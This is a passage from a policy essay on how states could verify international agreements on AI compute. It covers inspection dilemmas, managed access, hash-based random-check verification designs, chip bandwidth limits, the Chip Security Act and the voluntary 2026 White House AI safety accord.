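Daley connects this history to an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. A state will accept an agreement only if it can see enough to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a later crisis or war. Often no level of access is both high enough to reassure the inspecting state and low enough to be safe for the inspected one.

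AI may make the problem worse. As analysis improves, inspectors can detect more violations from the same records, but they can also infer more of the host's secrets. A level of access that both sides accepted one year might expose too much the next. Domestic opponents of the agreement could point to any remaining doubt and demand more access. Daley also warns that a country expecting to turn its lead in AI into a lasting advantage would have little reason to accept any monitoring, and better equipment would not change that.

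The objection applies much more strongly to some kinds of access than others. Oracle already tells investors roughly how many chips it has delivered to Abilene, so a count there would reveal little. But re-running a training job could expose the model, the data and the methods behind it. An agreement that covered only capacity could avoid most of the conflict, though it would not show what the chips were doing.

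### Revealing less to the inspector

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is managed access, in which inspectors may check an agreed point, such as the number of racks, while the host shields everything else, such as the screens. In the agreement Daley imagines, a joint office would receive only narrowly defined records and would ask for managed access when something looked wrong. Managed access would work well for hardware, because chips are large enough for inspectors to count without learning what they have calculated. It would help less with software, because the evidence inspectors need is often the information the host wants to keep secret.

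Technical designs are meant to deal with that problem. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which no confidential data leaves the building, even in encrypted form. It would work in four steps.

1. Network taps record the traffic and calculate a **hash** of each message, a short code that changes if the message changes and from which nobody can practically reconstruct the original.
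2. The verifier receives the signed hashes, and the operator keeps the messages.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random, and the operator has to enter the matching messages into an isolated computer. If the operator has altered a message, its hash no longer matches.
4. That computer checks the work and reports only what the two sides agreed in advance, such as whether it followed the rules.

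The operator also receives a copy of everything the taps send out, so it can check that they aren't leaking secrets. Neither side has to trust a chip made by the other, because each can repeat the calculations on its own hardware.

Random checks could be enough even if they covered only a small part of the work, because the verifier needs to catch a violation only once. As with serial numbers, if 1% of declared jobs were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false job. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

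The design would still be quite intrusive. Guards, cameras and inspectors would have to watch the equipment, and someone would have to monitor who enters the building. In a working draft, Cankaya sets a goal of a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and that installers could fit within weeks or months.

False alarms are another difficulty. A hash might fail to match because the operator cheated, or because of a software fault or a cosmic ray. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if it excused them all. The two sides would need to measure how often innocent errors occur and agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches.

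A simpler method is to restrict what chips can do instead of recording it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes limiting the data connections between a small group of chips, such as 128, and the outside. The chips could still exchange data freely among themselves and answer users' questions, but their outside link would be too slow for them to contribute efficiently to a large training run elsewhere. Inspectors would need to examine the cables but not the code. This would verify a narrower claim than re-running does, but it would also expose far less information.

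Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The five-year figure is a judgement, and the period would start when governments committed to the work, which they have not yet done. One of the proposed schemes combines monitoring hardware in each data centre with a shared facility that both sides have inspected and trust to process confidential evidence.

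### What exists in December 2026

No international body seems to be inspecting AI data centres. The closest equivalents are export checks, in which American officials or Nvidia try to confirm that chips are still where the buyer said they would be. Nvidia says it will keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, and its location software is meant to help with government audits. These checks could support or refute a claim about where chips are, but the public rarely sees the results.

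Congress may soon make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost the government about $12 million up to 2031. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. The act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

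The act's effect would depend on which methods it accepts. The US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version, allowed regular on-site audits, signal-delay checks or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. An audit by an outsider would count as an inspection. A company's certificate about its own chips would be only an assertion, although a false one could harm the company. Nvidia and other companies had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but Nvidia is about to require it from some of its customers.

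The most prominent new commitment to outside checks mainly covers controls on AI models, not computing capacity. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team to test the controls, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The auditor would assess whether the controls work, but not how many chips a company has or where they are.

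The accord is voluntary. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* notes that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, wording too vague to enforce. The accord names no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

In early December the companies set deadlines of 31 December for hiring external auditors and 31 January 2027 for having minimum internal standards in place, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Even if the companies later extended the audits to computing capacity, the audits would leave out Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, which did not sign the accord and are three of the five companies that Epoch AI credits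 with most of the world's AI chips.
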